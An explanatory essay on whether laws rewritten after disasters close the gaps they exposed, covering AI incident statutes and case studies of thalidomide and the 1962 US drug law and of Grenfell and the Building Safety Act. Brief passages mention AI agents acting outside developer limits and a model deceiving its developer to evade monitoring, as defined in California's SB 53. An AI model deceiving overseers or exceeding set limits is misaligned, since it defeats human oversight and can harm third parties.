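# Regulatory reform after serious AI incidents: do rules rewritten after a disaster close the gaps it exposed?

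## How an incident becomes a rule, and how to judge the result

Much of modern safety law was written or rewritten because something had gone badly wrong. Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, traces this pattern through cars, aircraft, chemical plants and oil platforms. For example, a dioxin release at Seveso in northern Italy in 1976 prompted European governments to adopt the Seveso directive on dangerous industrial substances. Lupo argues that this happens mostly because accidents reveal information, exposing weak points in complex technologies that nobody found in advance and workings that companies kept secret. The response can take decades. In 2008 the International Civil Aviation Organization introduced language standards for pilots and air traffic controllers in response to seven accidents, the earliest in 1976, that had killed 1,460 people.

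Serious incidents involving artificial intelligence now range from deaths linked to chatbots to break-ins by AI software, and legislatures have started to write laws in response. A serious incident is an event in which a product or system causes grave harm, or escapes its safeguards in a way that could have caused it, though some statutes define the term more narrowly. Such an incident often exposes a regulatory gap, meaning a risk, a company or a group of people that the existing rules did not cover. A new law does not show that the gap has closed. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) warn that a statute passed after a disaster does not prove that anyone learned from it, since many such laws just send more money to existing programmes.

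### Why incidents move legislatures

Most problems never get a legislature's attention. In a 1984 book, the American political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three streams that run more or less independently: problems, proposed solutions, and politics (elections, interest groups and the public mood). A policy window opens when the streams temporarily meet, so that people are worried about a problem, somebody has a workable solution ready, and politicians have a reason to adopt it.

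A disaster can raise concern overnight without providing a solution. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that attention often shifts abruptly to another problem before anyone can develop a solution from scratch, so most opportunities for reform pass unused. A legislature in a hurry will therefore tend to use a bill drafted earlier, possibly for a somewhat different problem, which is one way a new law can fail to address the event that prompted it.

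Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, tried to define which events have this power. His "potential focusing event" is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or reveals that harm is possible, the harm falls on a particular place or community, and the public learns of it at about the same time as officials. He calls these events "potential" because many disasters change nothing, and nobody can tell beforehand which ones will lead to change. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) found that the effect varies with the event and with who is already active in the field. After an accident, some groups work to widen the debate and others to contain it.

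DeLeo and colleagues found that COVID-19 did not fit the definition, even though the pandemic dominated the agenda in Congress. Experts had expected something of the kind, and the harm was widespread and prolonged. Some AI harms are similar. Distress or dependence that builds up across millions of chatbot conversations has no specific date, unlike a break-in. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) calls this sort of harm a "standing condition". It is hard to report at all under laws designed for single events.

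Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones instead asked why policy barely changes for decades and then changes all at once. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (2006), they and their colleagues explain that a small community of officials, specialists and companies normally runs each field out of public view and makes small adjustments. They call this community a policy monopoly when a single interest dominates it. A simple, attractive image usually protects the monopoly, as an image of progress and expertise once protected civil nuclear power. When that image loses credibility, outsiders get involved, and each move they make encourages another. For example, US federal spending on crime and justice, where Washington had previously done rather little, doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The newcomers often create institutions that remain after the public loses interest. So when a legislature writes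 a law in a few heated months, the law and its mistakes can govern an industry for a long time.

### From the event to the rule in force

Turning an incident into a working rule usually takes an inquiry, recommendations, a statute, secondary rules, enforcement and, some years later, revision. Some legislatures skip steps or take them out of order, for example by passing the statute before any inquiry has reported. Any of these steps can leave open a gap that the incident exposed.

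A gap can survive at the start of this process if nobody notices the incident. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. The organisations' own monitoring caught 24 of them. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits brought the other 456 to light. The true imbalance is probably smaller, since a company that quietly finds and fixes a fault seldom ends up in a public database.

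The event must then fit a legal definition. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several. The European Union's AI Act mostly requires that harm has already happened. California's SB 53, as the legislature passed it in 2025, treats the theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. Under such definitions, a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, will often go officially unrecorded. SB 53 does not require harm, however, when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. In aviation, by contrast, investigators must look into near misses too, under a no-blame principle.

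In many countries an inquiry comes next, and its terms of reference set what it will examine. In Britain, ministers have the final say on those terms, and a question they leave out may go unanswered. The Institute for Government's *How government inquiries succeed* (2025) adds that inquiries often begin without a clear, shared purpose. Inquiries are also slow, and Kingdon's window will usually have closed before they finish. According to the UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025), the statutory inquiries that had finished in the previous five years took nearly five years on average.

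Inquiry recommendations are not binding. Rutter (2018), in *NAO*, reported on a review by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, which found that government had accepted about 45% of the recommendations from the inquiries it reviewed and that some departments could not prove they had done anything specific in response. The Solicitors Journal's *Public inquiries* describes an 850-page list of healthcare recommendations going back to 1967, which appeared at the launch of the Thirlwall Inquiry, a hospital inquiry. Very few were marked green for "implemented". Some participants argued that the real record was much better than the table showed, so no one could say for certain what had changed. Since July 2025 the UK Government's *Public Inquiries* (2025) page has publicly tracked recommendations and official responses, and Dixon (2026), the minister for building safety,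 wrote that officials update it every quarter. The page makes neglect easier to see but does not compel anyone to act.

A statute is binding, but a bill changes before it passes. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes later work on Kingdon's theory that distinguishes between a window for getting a proposal onto the agenda and a window for getting it adopted, when vetoes and party numbers matter more than the original problem. Definitions and thresholds change during this second window. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI, tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or a billion dollars in damage, but the final text uses California's definition. Gomez and colleagues illustrate how much a high threshold can exclude with a hypothetical cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological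 harm. The breach would not meet SB 53's threshold for catastrophe, which is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in property damage.

Many statutes do little until an agency writes secondary rules, the detailed regulations that tell companies what to do. Yackee and Yackee (2019) matched US federal statutes with agency rules over forty years and found that agencies had issued binding regulations in response to only about 40% of the authorisations to regulate. In some of the other cases, Congress will have allowed a rule but not required one, and the agency reasonably saw no need for it. Missed deadlines are harder to excuse. In *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (2015), the R Street Institute found that agencies missed more than 1,400 deadlines from 1995 to 2014, about half of the total. It blamed unrealistic dates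 and the lack of any penalty for missing them.

US courts offer limited help when an agency delays a rule. Judges will dismiss a suit over a rule that the agency was free not to write, according to *Agency Delay*, a Congressional Research Service report. If the statute requires the rule but sets no deadline, they usually defer to the agency. Whether a statute requires a rule and sets a deadline can therefore decide whether the reform ever takes effect.

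Enforcement is the step least visible to outsiders. In 77.1% of the 480 incidents they studied, Mumtaz and colleagues found no evidence of the monitoring that the EU AI Act requires after a product's release. That figure doesn't count violations, because the incidents run from 2020 to 2026, the EU adopted the Act only in 2024, and software coded the incidents by searching reports for keywords. The rate of full or partial compliance was 87.5% for incidents that an organisation caught itself and 5.3% for the others, but the way an incident came to light was one of the inputs to the compliance score, so part of that difference comes from the scoring method. The study gives firmer evidence that the public record seldom shows whether anyone was doing the monitoring.

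Later revisions to the rule come after public attention has faded, while the industry is still involved. Baumgartner and Jones would expect a new regulator to survive this period, but revisions can still weaken its rules. Lupo describes one way this can happen, regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to dominate its regulator, often because only the companies have the technical knowledge. The US aviation regulator relies on industry engineers for some of its safety checks. Lupo thinks this can work well in aviation, where crashes hurt profits, and expects something similar in AI.

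### Resets and gradual reform

A legislative reset is a new statute or regulator, prompted by an incident, that changes the basis of the regime, for example from voluntary to mandatory duties. Gradual reform leaves that basis unchanged and proceeds through successive amendments, guidance, standards and court rulings. The classification doesn't depend on a law's length or how quickly it passed, so a 300-page Act passed in a week is still gradual reform if it mainly gives an existing programme more money.

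The British response to Piper Alpha narrowly counts as a reset rather than a gradual change. In 1988 a leak on this North Sea oil platform led to an explosion and a fire that killed 167 people. Britain then moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for production, to the Health and Safety Executive. Every offshore facility now needed a "safety case", a documented argument, based on risk analysis, that it was safe to operate. The change could be called gradual because the Executive already existed and regulated workplaces on land. I count it as a reset because the basis of the regime changed. The Executive was new to offshore safety and had no responsibility for production, and operators now had to make the case for their own safety.

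### Developers, deployers, users and third parties

In AI law, a frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Statutes define this group by the computing power used in training and sometimes also by revenue. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system made by someone else, such as a bank with a chatbot on its website. The customer who types questions into the chatbot is a user. A third party is someone who did not build, deploy or use the system but is affected by it, such as a person whose face appears in a fake image.

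An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by taking actions on computers with little human direction. An ordinary chatbot stops after it answers, but an agent asked to fix a software fault will read the files, run commands, check the results and try again, perhaps for hours, using whatever passwords and permissions it has. A loss-of-control incident occurs when an agent acts outside the limits its developer set. Agents matter for coverage because their mistakes can harm third parties who have no contract with the developer and may never have heard of it.

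### Four questions for a rewritten rule

A rule passes the repeat test if it would have applied to the incident that prompted it and would have changed what happened. Gomez and colleagues did something close to the first half of this test for incident reporting. They applied eight criteria of their own to ten AI incidents, asked at which point the criteria would have triggered an alarm and on what evidence, and then altered the facts to see when the result changed. Five incidents would have led to international escalation, two to a lower-level alert and three to neither. The exercise does not directly assess any statute, and reporting an incident does not necessarily prevent harm. Altering the facts is still useful, because a rule can cover the exact incident that inspired it and miss the same thing at a slightly smaller company.

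A rule's coverage includes both the duty-holders, meaning the people or companies it places obligations on, and the exposed people it protects. A rule can bind some duty-holders without protecting everyone exposed, most often because it has a threshold, a level of size, height, revenue, computing or harm below which it does not apply.

Judging a new rule includes checking whether it is in force and whether anyone enforces it, because a signed Act may still lack a start date, secondary rules or inspectors. It also includes checking whether the rule has lasted, by looking for amendments, court rulings and budget cuts in the years after. It is too early to judge whether a law from 2026 has lasted.

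The answers can differ, as an invented case shows. Suppose 200 care homes use an AI agent to calculate residents' medicine doses and enter them in the records. The agent misreads a unit, and 12 residents of one 30-bed home receive ten times the right dose and fall seriously ill. A frontier developer trained the underlying model. The homes are deployers, the nurses are users and the residents are third parties. The legislature then passes a law requiring a nurse to approve every dose in homes with 50 or more beds.

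The law fails the repeat test because it covers only homes with at least 50 beds, and the home in the incident had 30. The remedy itself is sound. If the home had had 60 beds, the law would have applied, and a nurse would very likely have spotted the tenfold dose. The law covers 80 of the 200 homes, or 40% of the deployers, but those homes house 6,400 of the 10,000 residents, or 64%. It places no duty on the developer.

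The agency has a year to write the approval procedure but takes three. Two years after that, inspectors have visited 20 of the 80 homes and found 15 following the procedure, so there is evidence of protection in 15 of the 200 homes. In the sixth year, after owners complain about the cost of nurses, an amendment raises the threshold to 100 beds. Only 14 homes, housing 1,900 people, are that large, so coverage falls from 64% of residents to 19%.

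## Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law: a reset that left some patients out

In the autumn of 1937 an American company, S. E. Massengill, sold a liquid version of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, that it hoped would appeal to children. The solvent was a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and nobody had tested the mixture for safety. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* puts the deaths at 71 adults and 34 children. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the remaining supply, and an FDA chronology records that they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. Selling an untested, poisonous medicine was legal, so the company's only offence was calling the product an "elixir", a word reserved for drugs containing ethanol.

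A bill to replace the weak 1906 drug law had been before Congress for five years. Ballentine (1981) writes in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that the parties had resolved most of their arguments by 1937 but Congress had stalled. In Kingdon's terms, a solution was ready when the problem arose. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act became law in June 1938 and required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The political scientists Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin have studied the Act's origins as a "policy tragedy". The safety requirement easily passes the repeat test, since it would have covered the elixir, and simple toxicity tests would almost certainly have shown that the solvent was poisonous.

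*The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman, 1977) describes weaknesses in the 1938 act. If the FDA did not reject an application within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug. The FDA could not demand evidence that a drug worked. And a company could send an unapproved drug to "qualified" investigators for testing, including on people, with almost no supervision.

### A bill about prices

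In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee opened hearings on drug prices. Witnesses described companies that made small changes to existing drugs, patented the results and promoted them heavily at high prices. Kefauver's bill therefore aimed to increase price competition and make companies prove their drugs worked. By the summer of 1962 the bill was losing momentum.

Thalidomide revived the bill that became the 1962 drug law. The German company Chemie Grünenthal introduced the drug in the late 1950s as a sedative, and doctors soon prescribed it for morning sickness as well. Companies sold it in 46 countries before Grünenthal withdrew it in November 1961. More than 10,000 children were born with deformities because their mothers had taken it.

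The American company Richardson-Merrell applied in September 1960 to sell thalidomide. According to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*, Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it. Frances Kelsey, a recently hired FDA medical officer, repeatedly found the application inadequate, and each time the 60-day review period restarted. The company gave up in March 1962, so the 1938 rule on sales had narrowly kept the drug off the American market.

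The gap was in the exemption for research. While it waited for a decision, Richardson-Merrell gave more than 2.5 million tablets to about 1,200 doctors, who passed them on to some 20,000 patients. The doctors had no legal duty to tell these patients that the drug was experimental. Seidman reports that 624 of the patients were pregnant and that ten deformed babies resulted. Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* gives at least 207 pregnant patients and 17 deformed infants. Seidman's count of babies is probably lower partly because it includes only those whose mothers got the drug from American sources and took it in the first three months of pregnancy. Poor records were also part of the problem.

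Congress passed a much revised bill in October 1962. It had lost most of its measures on price competition, as *Orphans in the Market* recounts, but kept the requirement to prove effectiveness. Kefauver had wanted that requirement mainly so that patients would not overpay for useless drugs.

### What each change would have done about thalidomide

The best-known part of the *Drug Amendments of 1962* requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, meaning adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. This requirement fails the repeat test because, although it would have applied to Richardson-Merrell's application, thalidomide did work. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* describes it as a very effective sedative that also relieved nausea.

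Charles Hooper and David Henderson, writing in Regulation (2024), argue that the 1962 rules as a whole would have done little to keep thalidomide off the American market. They quote two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who point to the kind of rodent used in testing. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* likewise notes that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals. This is a good argument against the statute itself, which left the safety standard roughly where the 1938 act had put it. It is weaker against later rules, because thalidomide does cause defects in rabbits, and in 1966 the FDA issued guidelines for animal reproduction studies that normally included rabbits.

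Delay might have protected Americans even without a better test. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, estimate that the FDA took about seven months to approve a new drug in 1962 and about 27 months after 1967, though they call the data crude. A seven-month review starting in September 1960 would have put thalidomide on sale in April 1961, while a 27-month review would have lasted until December 1962, a year after the drug's withdrawal in Germany. But this kind of protection depends on other countries selling the drug first, so there would have been no warning if every regulator had waited equally long.

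After 1962 no new drug could go on the market until the FDA had actively approved it, so a company could no longer sell a drug just because the agency had not objected. This is why the law counts as a legislative reset, and why people who want independent testing of AI models before release often cite it. The rule would have applied to Richardson-Merrell but would not have changed the outcome, because Kelsey had already blocked the drug. But with a less stubborn reviewer, or one who was off sick for two months, the old law would have let thalidomide onto the market and the new one would not. Seidman similarly argues that a safety system should not rely on luck and unusual courage.

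The controls on research come closest to addressing what went wrong. The statute let the government require animal test results before any human trial, signed agreements from investigators to supervise their patients, and proper records. FDA regulations made these requirements mandatory in early 1963. A company now had to submit a plan for its trials, and the FDA could stop them. Richardson-Merrell could hardly have distributed tablets to 1,200 doctors under this system. Once the news came from Germany, the FDA could have halted the trials and used the records to find the remaining tablets. The controls therefore pass the repeat test, although a well-run trial might still have enrolled some women in early pregnancy.

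The new consent rule closed only part of the gap. Researchers now had to tell people that a drug was experimental and obtain their agreement, except where they thought this "not feasible" or contrary to the patient's best interests. Time's *Medicine* presented the exceptions as a sensible way to protect double-blind trials, in which neither doctors nor patients know who is getting the real drug. An industry spokesman said that companies could accept them. Under this rule, some of the women given thalidomide would surely have refused an unapproved sedative. But nobody could have warned them about birth defects that were not yet known, and a doctor who feared upsetting an anxious patient could lawfully have said nothing. When the FDA later drew up a single consent standard for drugs and medical devices, two objectors wanted to keep the separate rules, but neither could name a situation in which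 a researcher might reasonably use the exceptions.

The 1962 law also required companies to keep and report records of patients' experience with approved drugs, and it allowed the government to suspend a drug immediately if it posed an imminent hazard. These provisions would not have affected the thalidomide cases in the United States, where the drug never went on sale, but they would have mattered a great deal if Kelsey had approved it.

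### The drugs already on the market

Requiring new drugs to be effective did not address the drugs already on sale. Between 1938 and 1962 the FDA had cleared thousands of products on safety alone, and doctors were still prescribing most of them. Congress treated these drugs as approved but allowed the FDA to withdraw any that still lacked evidence of effectiveness after two years. Congress also exempted some older products entirely, as long as their makers did not change the claims on the label.

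The FDA did not have the staff for a review this large. In June 1966, almost four years after the law passed, it hired the National Academy of Sciences to make the first assessment. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* reports that 30 panels of six experts reviewed about 3,400 formulations with 16,000 approved uses. They finished in three years and found only 12% of the drugs effective for all their claimed uses.

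That figure makes the old market look worse than it was, because a drug could fail on one claim and still be useful for another. By 1984 the FDA had classed 2,225 of 3,443 products as effective and 1,051 as ineffective, with 167 still undecided. Still, nearly a third had no good evidence behind them, and patients had been paying for many of them for years.

The remaining cases have taken far longer. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision on tablets combining oestrogen and androgen hormones dated 27 May 2026, more than 63 years after the law. Five proceedings are still open, including one on amphetamines, and the FDA lets companies keep selling those drugs until it decides. The review also had to deal with an even larger number of products that companies had sold without approval, on the grounds that they resembled approved ones.

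### Fewer new drugs

Proving that a drug works costs money, and the economist Sam Peltzman asked whether patients got enough in return. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), he counted new chemical entities, which are drugs built on a single chemical not previously marketed. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

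A fall after a law is not necessarily a fall because of it, so Peltzman estimated what would have happened otherwise. He assumed that companies want more drugs on the market when they expect the market to grow, and that each year they close part of the gap between the number they want and the number that already exist. Using data for 1948 to 1962, he estimated this equation:

new drugs in a year = −2,990 + 471 × log(prescriptions) + 46 × log(spending on doctors) − 0.67 × (drugs introduced since 1945)

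The first two variables are three-year averages centred two years earlier, to allow for development time. The 0.67 means that companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year. Peltzman then put the figures for the years after 1962 into the equation. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year, 25 more than companies introduced, and he attributed the whole difference to the law.

Peltzman concluded that ineffective drugs had been a fairly small problem before 1962, so he counted the drop in new drugs as a loss to patients. He reasoned that if companies had been overselling bad drugs, doctors would have found out and demand would have dropped within a few years, but it hardly did. He also checked the judgments of hospitals, state drug lists and the American Medical Association. He estimated that patients lost $300 million to $400 million a year from reduced innovation and about $50 million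 from weaker price competition, while saving at most $100 million to $150 million on useless drugs. The net cost was comparable to a tax of 5% to 10% on all drug purchases.

The FDA replied at Senate hearings in 1973 that the decline had begun before the law. New drugs had indeed fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before it passed. Peltzman's equation reproduces that fall, but he had fitted it to those same years, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. The FDA also argued that the number of truly important drugs had stayed steady. Peltzman answered that the FDA's criteria were subjective and that an unpublished version of the same list showed a significant shift.

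Grabowski and colleagues identified a more serious weakness in Peltzman's analysis, which blamed the law for everything his equation could not explain. Researchers might have been running out of easy discoveries, and thalidomide had made companies and doctors more cautious whatever the law required. Grabowski and colleagues therefore compared the United States with Britain, which had also been through the thalidomide disaster but did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. After adjusting for the British trend, they estimated that regulation had multiplied the cost of each new American drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, which was more than a third of the total increase in cost. Peltzman was probably right that the law held back new drugs,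 but wrong to attribute the whole decline to it.

Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, had demanded that Peltzman name one valuable drug that Americans could not get. Peltzman named two British heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol. Practolol turned out to be a poor example, because its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975 after it had damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings. But in 1974 the head of the FDA's drugs bureau retracted the agency's earlier denials that American patients were missing out. Seidman reports that the FDA had approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, largely because a single suspicious official could block them. The new law had not ended the dependence on individual reviewers that thalidomide had exposed.

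None of these figures shows whether the law was worth having. Peltzman's article deliberately leaves out drug safety, which was the reason most people supported the law. The costs fell unevenly, however, because a company has to pay for trials whether a drug will have a million buyers or a thousand. Treatments for rare diseases therefore became the hardest to justify. *Orphans in the Market* traces the idea of "orphan" drugs, which no company wants to develop, to this period. Congress began to subsidise these drugs in 1983.

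### Women left out of early trials

In 1977, the FDA guideline *General Considerations for the Clinical Evaluation of Drugs* advised companies to keep women of childbearing potential out of the first trials in humans and the early trials of effectiveness, except in trials for life-threatening diseases. These women could join later trials once there was some evidence that the drug worked and the animal reproduction studies were complete. The 1962 law had not excluded women from research. Thalidomide was one reason for the guideline, and another was diethylstilbestrol, a hormone that doctors had given to pregnant women and that researchers had linked in 1971 to cancer in their daughters.

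The definition covered nearly every premenopausal woman who could become pregnant, including women who used contraception, single women and women whose husbands had had vasectomies. The guideline protected foetuses from a real risk, but it did so by excluding millions of women who were not going to become pregnant.

Companies use early trials to learn how quickly the body clears a drug and what dose to use, so they often set doses from data on men. The FDA approved the sleeping pill zolpidem in 1992 with the same recommended dose for both sexes. In 2013 it halved the dose for women, because they clear the drug more slowly and some still had enough in their blood the next morning to impair their driving. Nobody can prove that the guideline caused this delay. In 2001 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government, found that eight of ten drugs withdrawn by companies since 1997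 had posed greater risks to women. For four of the eight, this may have been partly because doctors prescribed them more often to women.

The FDA dropped the restriction in 1993 and asked companies to analyse their results by sex, but it did not require them to include women in every trial. The change also did little for pregnant women, the group whose use of thalidomide had led to the disaster. In *Evolving Knowledge of the Teratogenicity of Medications in Human Pregnancy* (2011), Adam, Polifka and Friedman examined 172 drugs that the FDA had approved between 2000 and 2010. For 168 of them, there was too little evidence to determine the risk of birth defects.

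## The Grenfell Tower fire and the Building Safety Act: protection by height and ownership

Shortly before one in the morning on 14 June 2017, a fridge-freezer caught fire on the fourth floor of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London owned by the local council. The flames spread through the kitchen window to the cladding, the panels that contractors had fixed to the outside of the tower during a refurbishment finished the year before. The fire reached the roof about 20 minutes later. The fire brigade kept telling residents to stay in their flats until 2.47, by which time smoke had filled much of the only staircase. Seventy-two people died.

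In 2019 a public inquiry reported on the events of the night, and in 2024 it reported on the causes of the fire. The panels were aluminium composite material (ACM), two thin metal sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The building regulations in force during the refurbishment already required outer walls to resist the spread of fire adequately, and the inquiry found that Grenfell's did not. The regulatory gap was in the arrangements that should have ensured compliance with that rule.

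The official guidance let builders judge a panel by a rating called Class 0, which measured how fire behaved on the surface but revealed little about the plastic inside. Manufacturers also misled the market. Arconic, which made the panels, withheld bad test results from the body that certified them. Celotex, which made most of the insulation behind them, passed a fire test by adding fire-resistant boards to the test wall, then left the boards out of its marketing. The government knew from a 2001 test that similar panels burned violently, but it never published the result. According to Gowling WLG's *Grenfell Inquiry Phase 2* (2026), the inquiry also heard that no regulator had a "big picture view" of the building system.

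An earlier fire should have led the government to correct its guidance. In July 2009 six people, three of them children, died at Lakanal House, a 14-storey council block in south London where fire had also spread through panels on the outside. In March 2013 the coroner asked the government to rewrite the guidance on external fire spread more clearly and to encourage landlords to fit sprinklers in existing towers. Coroners can require only a reply to such requests. Officials planned a new edition of the guidance but had not produced it when Grenfell burned. Contractors installed Grenfell's panels in 2015 and 2016, so a prompt rewrite could have reached the designers in time.

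### The cladding ban and the new regulator

In December 2018 the government banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new blocks of flats, hospitals, care homes and student housing with a floor at least 18 metres above the ground. The ban also covers new walls on old buildings. It easily passes the repeat test, because Grenfell was 67 metres tall and its panels had a polyethylene core, which is clearly combustible. In 2022 the government also banned Grenfell-type panels in new work on buildings of any height. Neither ban applied to panels already on buildings.

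The Building Safety Act followed in April 2022. Its strictest rules apply to "higher-risk buildings". The Building Safety Regulator, which the Act created, defines these as buildings that are at least 18 metres high or have at least seven storeys, and that either contain two or more homes or are a hospital or care home. Height is measured from the ground to the floor of the top storey. The owner or manager of an occupied residential block this tall must register it, report dangerous events (including some near misses), and prepare a safety case of the kind that Britain required from oil platforms after Piper Alpha. For hospitals and care homes, only the construction rules apply.

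Construction now has to pass three checks, called gateways. At gateway 1, the planning stage, a developer must show that the design takes account of fire. BCIS's *Latest building control approval application data* (2026) describes gateway 2 as a "stop/go point", where the regulator examines the detailed plans and the team's competence before work can start. At gateway 3, the regulator checks the finished work before anyone moves in. Major work on an existing tower also needs approval.

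Developers could previously choose and pay a private inspector to approve a tall block, but now only the regulator can approve one. Most building work below the height threshold still goes to a council or private inspector under the older system.

The gateways would have applied to Grenfell's refurbishment, but might not have stopped it on their own. A regulator checking the plans in 2014 would have had the same unclear guidance and misleading certificates as everyone else. Product testing reform is the slowest part of the response. In February 2026, the housing ministry (MHCLG) acknowledged in *Government cracks down on unsafe and unregulated building products* that only about a third of construction products were regulated. It proposed a general safety requirement for the rest, and by September it was still analysing the consultation responses.

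### Who pays for the repairs

After Grenfell, surveyors found dangerous walls on thousands of other buildings. Most flat owners in England hold a long lease from a freeholder, who owns the building and can usually recover the cost of repairs from them through a service charge. Many leaseholders therefore received bills for defects they had not caused, sometimes for more than they could ever pay.

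The Act limits these bills in buildings that contain at least two dwellings and are at least 11 metres high or have at least five storeys. To qualify, a lease must date from before 14 February 2022. On that day, the leaseholder must either have had the flat as their main home or have owned no more than three UK properties, including the flat.

A leaseholder who qualifies pays nothing to remove unsafe cladding. For other historic safety defects, such as missing fire barriers, the leaseholder also pays nothing if any of these applies:

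- the landlord built the block or has links to the company that did
- the landlord's corporate group was worth more than £2 million for each affected building it owned
- the flat was worth less than £175,000, or £325,000 in London

Otherwise the Act caps the bill at £10,000, or £15,000 in London, spread over ten years. The cap rises to £50,000 for flats worth more than £1 million and to £100,000 for those worth more than £2 million.

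Suppose a 15-metre block outside London has 40 flats, each worth £250,000, and needs £1.2 million of new fire barriers, or £30,000 per flat. The landlord did not build the block and is not wealthy enough to be required to pay the full cost. Anna has lived in her flat since 2019, so she pays at most £10,000 and the landlord has to cover the rest. Ben bought the identical flat next door in 2024 as his only home, from an investor who had owned five properties on the relevant day, so he can be charged the full £30,000. If the investor had owned three properties, Ben would have had the same cap as Anna.

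Ben's problem arises because a lease keeps its status when the flat changes hands. MHCLG's *More people protected as government acts to make more homes safe* (2026) explains that the government fixed the date to stop people from exploiting the rules once they knew them. That is a fair reason to stop investors from rearranging their holdings, but it does not justify charging a later buyer who had no part in it. In October 2026 the government announced plans to raise the limit from three properties to six, which should help Ben. The change would not help him if the seller had owned seven, but ministers are also exploring ways to protect people who buy an unprotected flat as their only home.

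Leaseholders who have jointly bought their freehold are not covered by these protections, because they have no separate landlord who could pay. The government has promised them some money for the most dangerous and expensive internal defects.

These rules on cost address a second harm, which the search for dangerous buildings revealed. They would not have saved anyone at Grenfell, where most residents rented from the council.

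### Evacuation plans for disabled residents

Fifteen of the 37 disabled people who lived in Grenfell Tower died in the fire. In 2019 the inquiry recommended that the law require owners and managers of every high-rise residential building to prepare a personal emergency evacuation plan for each resident who might need help getting out. It also recommended that these plans be kept in a box on the premises where firefighters could find them.

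The government accepted the recommendations in principle, consulted on them, and in May 2022 refused to make the evacuation plans compulsory. It doubted that landlords could afford to keep staff on site day and night to carry people downstairs, and it worried that a slow evacuation might obstruct firefighters and other residents. It proposed instead that those responsible for some buildings should tell the fire service where disabled residents lived. The worry about staffing was reasonable, since many blocks have nobody on duty at night, but a plan can also involve measures that need no night staff, such as a better alarm, a move to a lower floor or an arrangement with a neighbour.

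A new government reversed the decision, and the regulations took effect in April 2026, six and a half years after the recommendation. Dixon, then the building safety minister, promised that there would be "no more delays". The rules cover residential buildings at least 18 metres high or with at least seven storeys. They also cover those above 11 metres where the fire plan is for everyone to leave at once. The person responsible for the building must:

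- try to identify residents who may need help to get out
- offer each of them an assessment of their own risks
- consider what measures would be reasonable and proportionate
- agree with the resident a written statement of what to do in a fire
- pass basic details to the fire service if the resident consents

The regulations would have covered Grenfell. Firefighters would have had a list of who needed help and on which floor, which might well have saved some people. However, the regulations do not require landlords to provide anyone to carry out a rescue, so a wheelchair user on an upper floor could have a properly completed plan and still have no way down.

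### Repairs, approvals and recommendations in 2026

The removal of Grenfell-type cladding from tall buildings is nearly finished. According to MHCLG's *Building Safety Remediation* (2026), 478 of the 516 high-rise buildings with these panels had completed the work by the end of July 2026, and 14 had not started. Progress on unsafe cladding of all kinds is much worse. Of the 4,697 buildings of 11 metres or more that the ministry was monitoring, 1,833 had finished and 2,146, containing about 104,000 homes, had not started. The ministry thought that another 1,100 to 2,600 buildings had yet to enter its programmes.

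In *Will the government's new remediation bill actually work?*, a November article, the housing journalist Peter Apps (2026) reports that 1,878 of 4,732 buildings are finished. That is 45 more than in July, but the number still unfinished fell by only ten, from 2,864 to 2,854, because new cases kept joining the list. Apps estimates that the job will take about three decades at the current pace. This is roughly right if owners finish 45 buildings a quarter and the ministry's high estimate of missing buildings is correct. But one slow quarter may be unrepresentative. The ministry counted more than 470 completions between December 2024 and October 2026, a rate that would imply about 16 to 22 years. Either way, many residents will still be waiting after 2029, the year by which the government expects every affected building over 11 metres to be safe or have a completion date.

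Apps blames much of the delay on disputes over who should pay and how much work is necessary. Developers are suing contractors, who are suing architects, who are suing manufacturers. Government funds cover cladding but not the other defects that workers often find behind it, and there are too few specialists to do all the work.

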